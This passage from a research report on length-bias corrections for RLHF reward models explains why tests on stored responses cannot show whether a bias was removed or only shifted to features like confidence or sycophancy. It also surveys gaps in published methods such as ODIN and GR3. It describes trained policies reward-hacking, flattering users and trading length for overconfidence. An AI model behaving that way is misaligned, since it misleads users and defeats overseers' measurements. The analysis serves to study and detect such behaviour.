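A reward for brevity could also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy did not clearly change.

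### Why stored examples cannot show whether a correction worked

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of stored responses. They may check how often it ranks the better response first, or whether its scores still correlate with length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measure of this kind can show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it to another feature or went too far, even if the true quality of every stored response is known.

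Testing a corrected reward model on stored responses gives the same results whichever policy later trains on the reward. Suppose two developers use the same corrected reward model. The first starts from a language model that hedges a lot in its long answers. Without a reward for length, its answers get shorter and sound more confident. The second starts from a model whose long answers contain more correct facts, so the same correction makes its answers less accurate. The test can't predict either change, because the stored responses contain no information about what goes along with length in each model's own writing.

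In the simplified case that the proof uses, where features follow a normal distribution, removing a length slope b changes the average of any other feature by

−(covariance of that feature with length) × b/β.

The covariance is taken over the reference model's answers and measures how much the two rise and fall together. The proof constructs four reference models with different covariances, so the same reward model, correction and stored responses produce four different outcomes.

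If the stored responses come from the reference model itself, a developer can get around this by giving each one the weight the optimal policy would give it. But the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses the reference model rarely produces, which is when reward hacking is most likely.

A direct test of the length correction compares two policies trained from the same model, one with the correction and one without. The developer measures the true quality of the policies' answers, along with features other than length that the reward model may overvalue. A short training run is enough, or the developer can instead have the reward model pick the best of several answers.

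| Quality of answers | Other unwanted features unchanged | Other unwanted features changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Improvement with a side effect |
| Unchanged | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The right-hand column is broader than the word "substitution" suggests because it includes decreases, such as when a correction also makes a policy less flattering. The test also depends on what the developer chooses to measure. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two or more starting models, and they accept that a bias could still move to an untracked feature.

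### What the successful studies did not measure

None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed had enough evidence to count as a success under this test. Answer quality fell in at least one setting for five of them, counting the re-test of calibration and nulling. Twelve improved quality, but their studies did not track enough other features. The other thirteen had no measurement that isolated the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers. No study checked whether the trained policy became more confident.

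GR3 was not part of the survey, but the same gap applies to its chat experiments.

| Correction | Result for the trained policy | Not measured |
|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | Preferred by three kinds of judge, with shorter answers | Other biases, or prompts from outside the training data's source |
| ODIN | Higher scores at the same length | Other biases, or a second starting model |
| Counterfactual pairs | Higher length-controlled win rate, with shorter answers | Other biases, or a second starting model |
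| Response-conditioned modelling | Better than the baseline after PPO | Whether a preference for certain formats affected the policy |
| Calibration | Higher length-controlled win rate after DPO | Other biases |
| Fitted curve | Higher length-controlled win rate, with shorter answers | Other biases |
| GR3 | Higher benchmark scores at half the length | The chat models' confidence and factual accuracy |

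Missing measurements do not show that these methods failed. A policy that won more comparisons with shorter answers probably improved by the judge's standards, and a large rise in factual errors might have reduced its wins. But a judge that favours confident answers, as the reward model does, would not detect a policy that had replaced length with confidence. Several of the results also depend on the length-controlled win rate, which is imperfect. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which telling one model to write longer or shorter answers moved its score between 23 and 29 per cent.

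GR3 used the same Skywork reward model as Lamparth and colleagues, so if that model rewards confidence, GR3's policies could earn that reward too. GR3's length penalty was much weaker than theirs and gave little credit for shortening a bad answer, which may have protected accuracy. Testing on factual questions without multiple-choice options would help settle whether it did.

### Known constants and estimated slopes

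The classical correction subtracts the known constant from every step, which restores each episode's original return exactly. The designer does not need to know how good any episode was, and the correction stays valid however the policy changes. The remedy in imitation learning is to include rewards for the absorbing state, which also requires no judgment about whether a long episode was worth its length.

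A length correction has to estimate the slope b, and a small error can matter. In the earlier example, the reference model stopped with probability 0.01 at each token, b was 0.0046 and β was 0.04. The optimal policy never stops if the slope remaining after the correction exceeds about 0.0004. If the estimate of b is 10 per cent too low, the remaining slope is 0.00046 and answers still run to the limit. If it is 10 per cent too high, the remaining slope is −0.00046 and the average answer shrinks from the reference model's 100 tokens to about 47. The effect would be milder in practice, because real answers vary less in length than in this example and training stops before the optimum. A known per-step offset can be subtracted without any such error.

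More data won't fix the estimate if good answers tend to be longer. A regression of the score on length finds

b + (covariance of q with length) / (variance of length).

Suppose the bias adds 0.003 per token, and quality adds another 0.002 per token on average because longer answers cover more. The regression gives the sum, 0.005. If a developer subtracts that amount, the net reward for a token of useful explanation is 0.003 + 0.002 − 0.005 = 0, so training no longer rewards the policy for explaining anything. Forcing the correlation between quality and length to zero, as ODIN and the fitted curve try to do, risks the same result.

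One partial check is to subtract only a fraction of the estimated slope, and Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying several fractions whenever a correction fails to improve quality. If a smaller correction helps, the full one was too strong, but if no fraction helps, the correction was probably removing information about quality along with the bias.

An exact correction can still make training worse. When researchers removed the survival bonus from Walker2D, the walker fell forward. They could put the bonus back, but a developer who removes too much of the reward for length can't restore only the part that came from useful detail without a way to measure it.

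Counterfactual pairs come closest to measuring b directly, because the two answers differ in length but are meant to have the same content. Their accuracy depends on how well the answers are rewritten. If the longer version adds a mistake or a helpful example, the difference in score again reflects quality as well as length.
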